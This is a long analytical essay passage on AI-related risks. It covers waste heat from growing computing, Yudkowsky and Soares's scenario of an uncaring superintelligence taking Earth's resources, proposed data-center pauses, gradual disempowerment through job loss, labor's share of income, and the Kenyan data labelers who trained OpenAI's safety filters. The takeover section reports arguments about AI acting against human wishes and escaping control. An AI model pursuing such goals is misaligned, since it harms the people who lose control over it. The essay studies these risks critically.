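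Competition can use up a shared resource even when nobody wants that, as fishing fleets have shown many times. But the catastrophe scenario requires governments to fail completely. Quotas have saved some fisheries, and the companies in the scenario depend for years on land, permits and power lines that governments control. The version in which other countries have looser rules is the most convincing, because it explains why governments that understood the problem might still not act.

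Of the three resources, oxygen is the least likely to run short. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists coal, oil and gas resources worth about 640,000 exajoules, roughly a thousand times what the world now uses in a year. Burning all of it would consume around 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which would feel like moving about 350 meters higher in altitude. The resulting climate change would kill people long before they ran short of oxygen. Shortages of farmland and water are more realistic, because both are already scarce in many places and a data center or factory can take them from one town at a time.

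### How long until waste heat matters

Growth in energy use could also kill people directly. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Power from fossil fuels, nuclear fission or fusion adds heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and Earth has to get warmer to radiate it into space. Unlike carbon emissions, this heat would be a problem even with clean fusion power.

Waste heat is a very small problem today. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate that all human energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square meter of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added. Data centers account for about 0.0001 watts per square meter, or about 1/25,000 of the warming from those gases.

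Exponential growth could change that eventually. The 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025 is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, and 1% of that is 1,200 TW. The IEA's newest forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 16% a year. If that rate never slowed:

485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 55 GW

1,200 TW ÷ 55 GW = about 22,000

ln(22,000) ÷ ln(1.16) = 10.0 ÷ 0.148 = about 67 years

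So data centers would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in roughly 70 years. Balbi and Lingam give a formula for the warming this would cause. Let Q be the waste heat per square meter, S the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, A the fraction that Earth reflects, and T₀ the starting temperature in kelvins:

ΔT ÷ T₀ = (1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1

At 1% of absorbed sunlight, the part after the "1 +" equals 0.01, and with T₀ at 288 K (15 °C), the formula gives about 0.7 °C of warming. That is probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice. When Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations for the continental United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Reaching 1% would add seriously to global warming but would not make Earth uninhabitable. Reaching 10% would take only about 16 more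 years and would add about 7 °C.

Solar power uses sunlight that already reaches Earth, but it would still add heat because panels are darker than much of the ground they cover and reflect less of that sunlight. For perfectly efficient panels that reflect 10% of sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's equations imply about a fifth as much extra heat as fusion would add. Real panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so they would need five times the area, which could cancel the advantage over fusion. Generating 1,200 TW this way would also take an area of panels slightly larger than Africa, so people would run out of farmland well before the heat became noticeable.

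Other published figures look more alarming, mainly because they start and end in different places:

| Starting point | End point | Growth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1% of absorbed sunlight | 16% a year | About 70 years |
| Data centers | Oceans boil | 16% a year | About 110 years |
| All human energy use (Nachtrieb and Smith) | Oceans boil | 15% a year | 67 years |
| All human energy use (Murphy) | Oceans boil | 2.3% a year | Just over 400 years |
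| Data centers | 1% of absorbed sunlight | Doubles every year | About 14 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith get 67 years by assuming that all the world's energy use, not just that of computing, grows at the recent rate for data centers. This is a mistake if the aim is to predict the effect of AI. Their own model has AI's energy use growing at 15% a year and all other use at 2%. They also attribute all data centers' electricity use to AI. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post about the paper on DSHR's Blog, rightly notes that Earth would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled, but wrongly assumes that the 67-year calculation starts from data centers' energy use alone.

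They do make one useful point, that fuel wouldn't run out before the oceans boiled. The deuterium in seawater could supply fusion plants with over twenty million times as much energy as the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. By their numbers, it would last more than twice as long as it would take to boil the oceans.

Growth would almost certainly stop for other reasons. Nachtrieb and Smith suggest several, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training. In anything like the present economy, the cost alone would be enough to stop it. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, 1,200 TW would cost about $500 trillion a year, more than four times what the world now produces. One of them works at the rocket company Blue Origin, and they call solar collection in space "the obvious next step", so some readers may want to be cautious about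 their urgency.

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy used the same calculation to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. He extended the historical growth rate of about 2.3% a year to the point where the oceans boil, to show that such growth can't continue. He thinks it implausible that the economy will ever grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern. That is the sensible way to read a 70-year extrapolation if people are still deciding how much to build.

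### What Yudkowsky and Soares assume instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They think heat is one way people could then die. Yudkowsky said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that if fusion plants and computing centers expand unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" (quoted in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs would use the world's resources for their own ends, and that "we tend to die as a side effect".

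This argument assumes that a superintelligence can design better power plants and factories than people can, that those factories can build more factories, and that nobody can stop it. It doesn't use the IEA's growth rate. Going from 55 GW to 1,200 TW takes between 14 and 15 doublings. Data centers growing at 16% a year double about every five years. If automated factories doubled every year instead, the increase would take about 14 years, and if they doubled every month, it would take little more than a year. Nobody knows how fast such factories could grow. Self-copying systems such as bacteria and algae can double within hours or days, but an industry also needs mines, chip plants and transport.

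The assumption that the AI doesn't care about people is just as important. It would give up very little in the long run by keeping Earth livable, because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's output. An AI that cared even slightly about people could build most of its infrastructure in space or accept slower growth on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* that AI is "unlikely to care about us even a small amount". Even an AI beyond human control might leave Earth habitable if they are wrong. If they are right, overheating is only one of many ways people could die, and others would probably be faster.

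In this argument, waste heat is a consequence of losing control, and today's electricity use has very little bearing on it. Halving the power that data centers use now would delay the 1,200 TW mark by one doubling, which is about five years in the IEA extrapolation but only a month for a superintelligence whose factories doubled every month. Anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore try to prevent the loss of control rather than make data centers more efficient.

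### Proposals to pause data center construction

Some politicians want to address AI's environmental footprint, job losses and loss of control together by stopping data center construction. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction until Congress passes national safeguards. The safeguards would have to prevent data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, protect workers from losing out to AI, and require the government to review AI products for safety before release. Sanders has also warned that people could lose control of AI that becomes smarter than they are.

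It makes some sense to combine environmental, labor and catastrophic risk concerns, because data centers are involved in all three. They use electricity and water, run the models that replace workers, and provide the computing developers need to make models more capable. They are also large, expensive and easy to find, so a ban on building them would be much easier to enforce than a ban on certain kinds of research.

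Congress has not passed the bill, and the Trump administration wants companies to build data centers faster. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Narrower pauses have gotten further. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents worried that a proposed data center would threaten their drinking water. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centers in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill. These measures mainly concerned power, water and land, which local and state governments already regulate.

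Opponents of a national moratorium most often object that companies would build in other countries and that China would take the lead. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. That might slow some countries, but China also makes its own chips. Moving construction to China could raise emissions, since Chinese data centers depend more on coal than American ones do.

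A moratorium would also quickly eliminate many data center construction jobs before it saved any others. Companies could meanwhile keep replacing office workers with models running in the data centers they already have, and they might benefit because new competitors couldn't build their own. Developers could also keep improving their software and putting better chips in existing buildings. Once the pause ended, they might build very fast to catch up, which would be bad for anyone who wants AI to advance gradually.

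Combining complaints about electricity bills, emissions and loss of control creates a bigger but possibly fragile coalition. Technology companies could promise to pay for their own power plants, which would satisfy many people who are angry about their bills but do nothing about loss of control. A special electricity rate for data centers addresses bills more directly than a construction ban does, and a carbon price does the same for emissions. People mainly concerned about loss of control might prefer limits on the largest training runs, which would still let developers build data centers for hospitals and banks.

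The environmental case for a pause rests on local water, air quality and household bills, which a single data center can noticeably affect. A pause would have only a tiny effect on the climate, since preventing 350 million tonnes of emissions a year for five years would avoid less than 0.001 °C of warming. If a pause lowered existential risk, it would do so almost entirely by giving people more time to make AI safe, not by cutting emissions.

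## Job displacement as a route to loss of human control

Job displacement could be one cause of loss of human control, while AI's electricity use is only weakly linked to it. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who hand their work to AI may forget how to run things themselves. A more political version of the argument is that people could lose bargaining power. Governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need them, and AI could end that need.

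*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), later published as the conference paper *Position*, argues that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI seizing power or planning to. In its account, economies, governments and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without people. If AI becomes the cheaper option in almost every role, the pressure to serve those interests weakens. Steady, modest improvements in AI would be enough to cause this.

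### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need their work. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, a refusal the plotters would not have faced with obedient drones.

Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Wages then make up less of national income, so ordinary people account for a smaller share of spending, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. AI also takes over decisions about investment and hiring, so fewer people are in a position to object.

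Governments need people to pay taxes, to staff the army and the civil service, and to accept being governed. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI systems in place of soldiers and civil servants has less to fear from an angry population.

The argument about culture is that, until now, a culture has had to keep its members alive and productive, since a group whose beliefs stopped it from growing food would not last long. If AI does the work, harmful ideas can keep spreading without weakening the society that holds them. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and some people would have AI companions instead of human ones.

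Kulveit and colleagues think each of these losses speeds up the others. Companies that depend on AI can spend their profits on lobbying against limits. A government that depends on those companies for revenue is inclined to go along, and voters who get their news and companionship from AI may not object. This makes it hard to fix one part alone. For example, a country could pass a good law on AI in the civil service and then repeal it under pressure from companies or voters.

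The loss of control could vary in severity. People might grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or they might become unable to get the resources they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* shows the second outcome in a flowchart where capable AI spreads through the economy, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. To count as existential, the loss also has to be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues argue for permanence better than Kasirzadeh does in her 2040 scenario, because people who have lost their leverage would have no obvious way to regain it.

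The historical premise is weaker, because rulers have often treated people terribly even while depending heavily on their labor. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the 14th century, serfdom declined in western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries. Being needed helps people only if they can also refuse to work, move elsewhere or organize.

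### An example with taxes

Invented numbers show how the state's incentives could change. Suppose labor receives 60% of national income and the owners of capital receive the other 40%. The government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 15%. Then AI halves labor's share:

| | Labor's share is 60% | Labor's share is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from labor | 30% × 60 = 18 | 30% × 30 = 9 |
| Tax from capital | 15% × 40 = 6 | 15% × 70 = 10.5 |
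| Total, as % of national income | 24 | 19.5 |
| Labor's part of tax revenue | 75% | 46% |

The government now gets more than half of its revenue from capital, so it has more reason to listen to capital owners. It also collects a smaller share of national income, though it would raise as much money as before if the economy had grown by 23%.

Raising the tax on capital to about 21.4% would restore revenue to 24% of national income, but labor's share of revenue would fall further, to 37.5%. The measure that would best pay for unemployment benefits would therefore also make the government more dependent on capital owners.

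This simplified example leaves out sales taxes and treats workers and owners as separate people, although many workers own shares or have pensions. Even at 46%, no government could ignore the source of nearly half its money. The example supports a claim about the direction of change, and the worry becomes serious only if labor's share keeps falling.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025) compares this future to life in states that depend on oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One reason is that a government that gets its money from natural resources gains little by building schools, because it doesn't need educated taxpayers.

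Drago and Laine think that AI able to replace workers would give governments and companies a stronger form of the same incentive. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and they still need a few people to run the wells. AI would keep improving and could eventually do even the few jobs that still needed people.

They also respond to the claim that humans will always do some jobs. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, they argue, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to fund the school. This is a good argument about public schools in a country whose government no longer cares what parents want, but a much weaker one where the government still has to win elections.

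The evidence for a resource curse in oil states is mixed. Resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds the variation among them more interesting. Norway and Botswana prospered, while Nigeria and Venezuela did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political resource curse may exist only in certain periods and places. The United States and Canada industrialized partly on resource revenues in the late 19th and early 20th centuries and stayed democratic.

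Norway is the exception people cite most. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state brought oil under political control by taking a large part in production and setting taxes that guaranteed it a large income. A study from PESD, an energy research program at Stanford, describes the history as messy but finds that Norway's institutions could restrain its national oil company at a few key moments.

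Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government. They doubt that other countries can copy it, because Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

That finding is more reassuring than they make it sound. Many of the countries where companies are building and adopting AI fastest are already democracies, as Norway was when it found oil in 1969 and Equatorial Guinea was not when it found its own. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, but this doesn't mean that oil destroys democracies. If AI works like oil, people living under authoritarian governments, including China's,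 have the most to fear.

Drago and Laine suggest that people will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when a typical rich country's government revenue starts to resemble an oil state's. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. By their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. But Norwegians are among the richest people in the world and most Congolese live in extreme poverty, so this measure doesn't show whether a country is suffering from such a curse.

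Drago and Laine's comparison of two dictatorships is more useful. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, early childhood deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, attribute such differences to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. If so, AI would remove the pressure that led Oman's government to invest in its people.

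Norway also isn't a full test of the argument. About 70% of its revenue comes from other sources, and its government still needs people to work. The richest Gulf monarchies come closer, since their citizens get public jobs and free healthcare but have little say in how they are governed. That arrangement seems a more likely result of the intelligence curse in a wealthy country than mass starvation.

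The analogy also leaves out problems that oil states don't have. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because the oil fields can't move, but an AI company can move its profits and many of its servers abroad. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so they could lose income tax from their workers and get little in return, leaving them worse off than an oil state.

### What economists expect to happen to labor's share

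All of this depends on a large fall in labor's share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official statistics in which the US share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Over the same period, American social spending grew faster than the economy, mostly on healthcare and pensions. So a fall of nine percentage points doesn't by itself make a democracy stop spending on its people, but halving labor's share from 60% would be more than three times as large a fall.

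Whether AI lowers the share depends on how easily it replaces people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly employers switch between workers and AI when their relative cost changes. In a standard model where L is the amount of labor, A is the amount of AI and c is a constant:

labor income ÷ AI income = c × (L ÷ A)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, so quadrupling AI while the workforce stays the same halves labor's income relative to AI's. If σ is ½, the exponent is −1, and the same increase quadruples labor's relative income, because each worker becomes a bottleneck. The dividing line is σ = 1, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves the same threshold for labor's share of the whole economy.

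In the paper's baseline case, labor starts with 53% of output, and 10% more AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%. Workers are better off, but their share falls by about 1%, to 52.5%. These figures imply that σ is 2. Holding the share of other capital fixed, AI would have to grow about 22-fold before labor's share reached 30%. A formula fitted to something like today's economy may not hold after that much growth, especially if AI becomes able to do jobs it can't do now.

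*Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the United States while lowering labor's share of income. Most public debate is about wages and layoffs, which would not show this decline. A country could have full employment and rising pay for twenty years while workers' economic importance steadily fell.

Full automation would be different. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and cites several models that predict a steep fall in labor's share of income as such AI gets cheaper. Inequality would rise by default because people can sell only their own labor but can own unlimited capital. The UN panel's model of collapsing wages also belongs with these models of full automation.

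Economists are far from agreeing that this will happen. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and finds that their results depend heavily on their assumptions. One model, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, includes scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. The models do give a reasonable idea of what to watch, which is whether some essential work still requires people. If it does, the danger is much smaller than if AI can replace them in nearly everything.

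### Whether comparative advantage protects workers

Some economists object that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade when each does what it is relatively good at. A lawyer who types faster than any typist may still hire one, because an hour of typing costs the lawyer an hour of legal fees.

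While chips are scarce, people could still earn good money for work that AI can also do. Suppose a person takes an hour to do a shop's accounts. An AI could do them too, but only by using chips that could otherwise do $200 worth of drug design in that time, so a person could charge almost $200. If factories keep making more chips, the most valuable work gets done and the additional chips go to less valuable work. Once running the AI costs $2 and there are chips to spare, nobody will pay a person more than about $2 for the accounts.

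Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to sell, but not that they can live on what it earns. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models how AI affects different groups of workers. In its model, the price of AI sets the wages of people it can replace, so their pay falls as AI gets more productive, even if they keep their jobs, while the wages of people who help build AI and work alongside it grow faster than the economy.

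The objection is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is a weaker reason to doubt the argument about power, because someone who keeps a job at $2 an hour has very little bargaining power, and even well-paid workers can become a small part of the economy.

### Whether votes and capital are enough

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes the most detailed case against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He agrees that people could stop earning wages, but argues that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to human owners, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that.

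This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. It doesn't show that most individuals would keep theirs, as Davidson acknowledges, since he expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital. People with no savings can't live on investments, even if AI could manage them well. In 2025, most Americans also couldn't legally buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which were privately held.

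Capital is also riskier to depend on than a wage. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn money, but someone who lives entirely on investments would have nothing to fall back on. Property rights exist because courts and police enforce them, so people would depend more on the state when, according to this argument, it had less reason to care about them.

Votes are a better defense. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare, partly because so many of them vote. This counts strongly against the view that states serve only economically useful people. But retired people have some advantages that a permanently unemployed population would lack. They paid taxes for decades, and most workers have older relatives and expect to retire too.

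Supporting everyone would also be cheap in a very productive economy. Giving every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.7 trillion, or around 9% of what the country now produces. If output rose tenfold, as in the UN panel's model of full automation, the same payments would cost less than 1%. A cost that small would hardly make a state fall behind competitors that spent the money on AI, which is Drago and Laine's worry about a basic income. The risk is that the people in charge won't want to pay and nobody will be able to make them.

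Davidson thinks such a small group would stay in control. He can't see how the leaders of a few countries and companies would lose power to AI that gives them honest advice, unless there is "misalignment", meaning AI has goals its developers didn't intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

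He may well be right, but his objection affects what to call the outcome more than how bad it is. If a few hundred people controlled everything forever, this could still meet Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe, which include a tyranny that no one can overthrow. This route would also begin with most people losing their economic value. Whether AI or a small elite ends up in charge therefore matters little in deciding whether job displacement is a risk factor.

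### Whether AI could defend its users

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks that giving everyone a personal AI that gives them good advice and negotiates for them would help only a little, because companies and governments could afford much better ones.

A large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers can, but it still relies on human thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. Kulveit expects this to end when a cheap personal model faces the best model a corporation can run. A company's AI systems can also share plans and work toward a single goal, while millions of personal ones would each represent someone with different interests. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state committed to protecting them.

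An AI representative also can't create bargaining power that its user doesn't have. It could tell a warehouse worker about a benefit or help organize a campaign before an election. But if robots have replaced the worker and the government no longer fears elections, the worker may have nothing left to negotiate with. Personal AI is therefore most useful early on, while people's votes and labor still give them substantial bargaining power.

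Davidson also objects that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with more knowledge and better AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide toward catastrophe without real opposition. In their scenarios, every feedback loop makes things worse, whereas real societies also have loops that counteract the harm, because people notice what is happening, argue about it and organize. Jedlička thinks the biggest disruption might come from people's reaction to the AI they expect, before it arrives.

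The local pauses on data center construction are a small example of such resistance. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to distrust any scenario that assumes events will proceed without interruption, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and conflict could bring dangers of its own. Resistance should also get harder with time, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while companies need workers. So people can probably respond as the problem develops, if they act before most of the displacement has happened.

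### Amodei's list of risks

The argument has also reached the head of a leading AI company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers on January 26, 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The blogger madplay, in *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, contrasts it with Amodei's more optimistic essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was about the benefits of powerful AI. A summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) gives its five categories of risk:

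- autonomy, meaning AI systems that act against human wishes
- misuse for destruction
- misuse for seizing power
- economic disruption
- indirect effects

Economic disruption is therefore listed as a major risk in its own right, alongside weapons and loss of control. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The layoffs that companies have attributed to AI so far are tiny in comparison, but his forecast period runs until 2031.

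An abstract of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) pairs job displacement with "unprecedented wealth concentration" and calls for policies that protect democratic stability as well as economic equity. The argument is therefore partly about power, like that of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Environmental harm is not one of the essay's five categories and would have to be added under indirect effects.

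Amodei includes job loss among the five biggest dangers of AI, but his company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no category for it. A chief executive can reasonably think that governments should handle job loss, so a harm's absence from a company's framework does not mean that the person in charge considers it minor.

### How the remedies change

When a taxonomy lists job displacement as a harm, the concern is for the people who lose work and what would make up for it, whereas the concern with displacement as a risk factor is everyone's bargaining power, including that of people who still have jobs. A recession that put five million people out of work for two years would be a disaster for them but would barely matter as a risk factor, because employers would need them again afterward. The risk could be severe if AI made work unnecessary, even if everyone got a comfortable income and there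 was little hardship.

The two views therefore favor different policies:

| Policy | Effect on displaced workers | Effect on people's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps if there are jobs to train for | Helps until AI can do the new jobs |
| Basic income | Helps a lot | Small, since a government can stop paying it |
| Higher taxes on capital | Helps by funding benefits | Mixed, since revenue comes to depend more on capital owners |
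| Broad ownership of AI companies | Helps if the shares pay enough | Helps if owners can vote their shares and courts protect them |
| Keeping people in the army, police and civil service | Helps very few | Helps directly, since those people can refuse orders |

Basic income is probably the best way to prevent poverty if wages collapse, but people who live on it depend entirely on whoever pays it. Writing it into a constitution, or paying it from a fund that politicians can't easily raid, would make it safer. Norway's experience suggests that such arrangements can last, at least where good institutions already existed.

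Taxing capital has support from the companies that would have to pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* quotes Amodei saying in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies in particular. OpenAI proposed in 2026 that governments rely more on taxing capital gains, corporate income and returns from AI. These taxes make the state more dependent on capital owners, but they are worth having because without them the government would depend on the same owners and also have no money for anyone else. The public would gain more bargaining power by owning part of the capital, as Norwegians own their oil fund, than by only taxing it.

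The risk-factor view also requires different statistics. Layoffs and unemployment measure hardship reasonably well, but someone worried about bargaining power would want to track labor's share of income, the sources of tax revenue, how widely people own capital, and how many soldiers and officials a government needs to enforce its decisions. Governments already publish figures on most of these but don't usually treat them as evidence about AI risk.

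## Data workers and the safety training they perform

Some of the people who have made AI models safer had little bargaining power. Most risk lists leave out their work, even though developers have relied on it for safety training. The best-documented case is a small project in Nairobi, where about three dozen people labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama.

### What Sama's workers did

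OpenAI trained GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine, reports that OpenAI decided to build a second AI system to detect toxic text. People label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and the detector learns to recognize similar text. OpenAI could then use the detector to block toxic answers before ChatGPT's users saw them, and to clean the training data for later models.

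Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages to label. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, called itself an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers in Kenya contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text, which OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT.

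Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, according to the payslips and interviews that Perrigo used. The contracts set OpenAI's rate at $12.50 an hour, so the workers received between 11% and 16% of the fee:

$1.32 ÷ $12.50 = about 11%

$2.00 ÷ $12.50 = 16%

Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, which would be 12% to 30%, but wouldn't say which jobs paid near the top of it. It also pointed out that the $12.50 covered offices, benefits and team leaders. That is a fair point, and the percentages don't show how much profit Sama made. But $1.32 was low even for Nairobi, where the minimum wage for a receptionist was $1.52 an hour. (That comparison slightly overstates the gap if the minimum is a figure before tax.)

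Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, enough to pay for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Adding $2 an hour would have cost $24,000 and at least doubled most workers' pay. When TIME published its story, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

### The harm and the companies' replies

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. They could see counselors, but said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to work faster. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions. Sama denied this and said workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time.

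OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Even if OpenAI believed this, a company that sends out descriptions of child abuse for labeling should check what happens to the people who read them.

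Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended eight months early, and accounts of the reason differ. In February 2022, Sama began a separate project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and some were listed in a billing document under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it never wanted such images and didn't open them. Sama then canceled all its work for OpenAI. But workers said managers told them the reason was a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after that article was published, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company was winding down the OpenAI work.

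Canceling the contracts ended the workers' exposure to the material, but most of them moved to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the work had been a way to provide for their families. A ban on this kind of labeling would therefore be a poor remedy unless it came with other work or compensation.

### The Kenyan court cases

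The main lawsuits in Kenya concern Facebook content moderators who worked for Sama, not the people who labeled text for OpenAI. Moderators decide whether posts should stay online, but much of the material they review is similar to what the labelers read, and their decisions can also help train automated filters.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. His claims include human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In March 2023, another 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta had replaced Sama with a different contractor and allegedly told the new contractor not to hire them.

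Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias) describes how the courts rejected this argument. One judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked with its software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal let both cases go to trial. The same reasoning might apply to an AI developer that supplies the tools and instructions its labelers use, though these rulings don't settle that question.

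The workers have won the right to sue but have not won their case. Mediation failed in 2023, and their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using it to stall. Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, reports that the court postponed a ruling in the larger case again in February 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million).

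The moderators may also have trouble collecting from Sama if they win. Meta ended a major contract with the company in April 2026, and Sama announced more than 1,000 layoffs (AP, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). In November, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). The dispute over who employed the moderators therefore matters much more, because Meta could easily pay a large award and a liquidated contractor might not be able to.

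It also shows a weakness of suing contractors. The workers are harmed when a client leaves, and the client can buy the same service elsewhere. *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by the labor rights group Equidem, accuses Meta of doing this to avoid accountability. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that supports the workers, wants compensation, investigations and stricter rules for the outsourcing industry.

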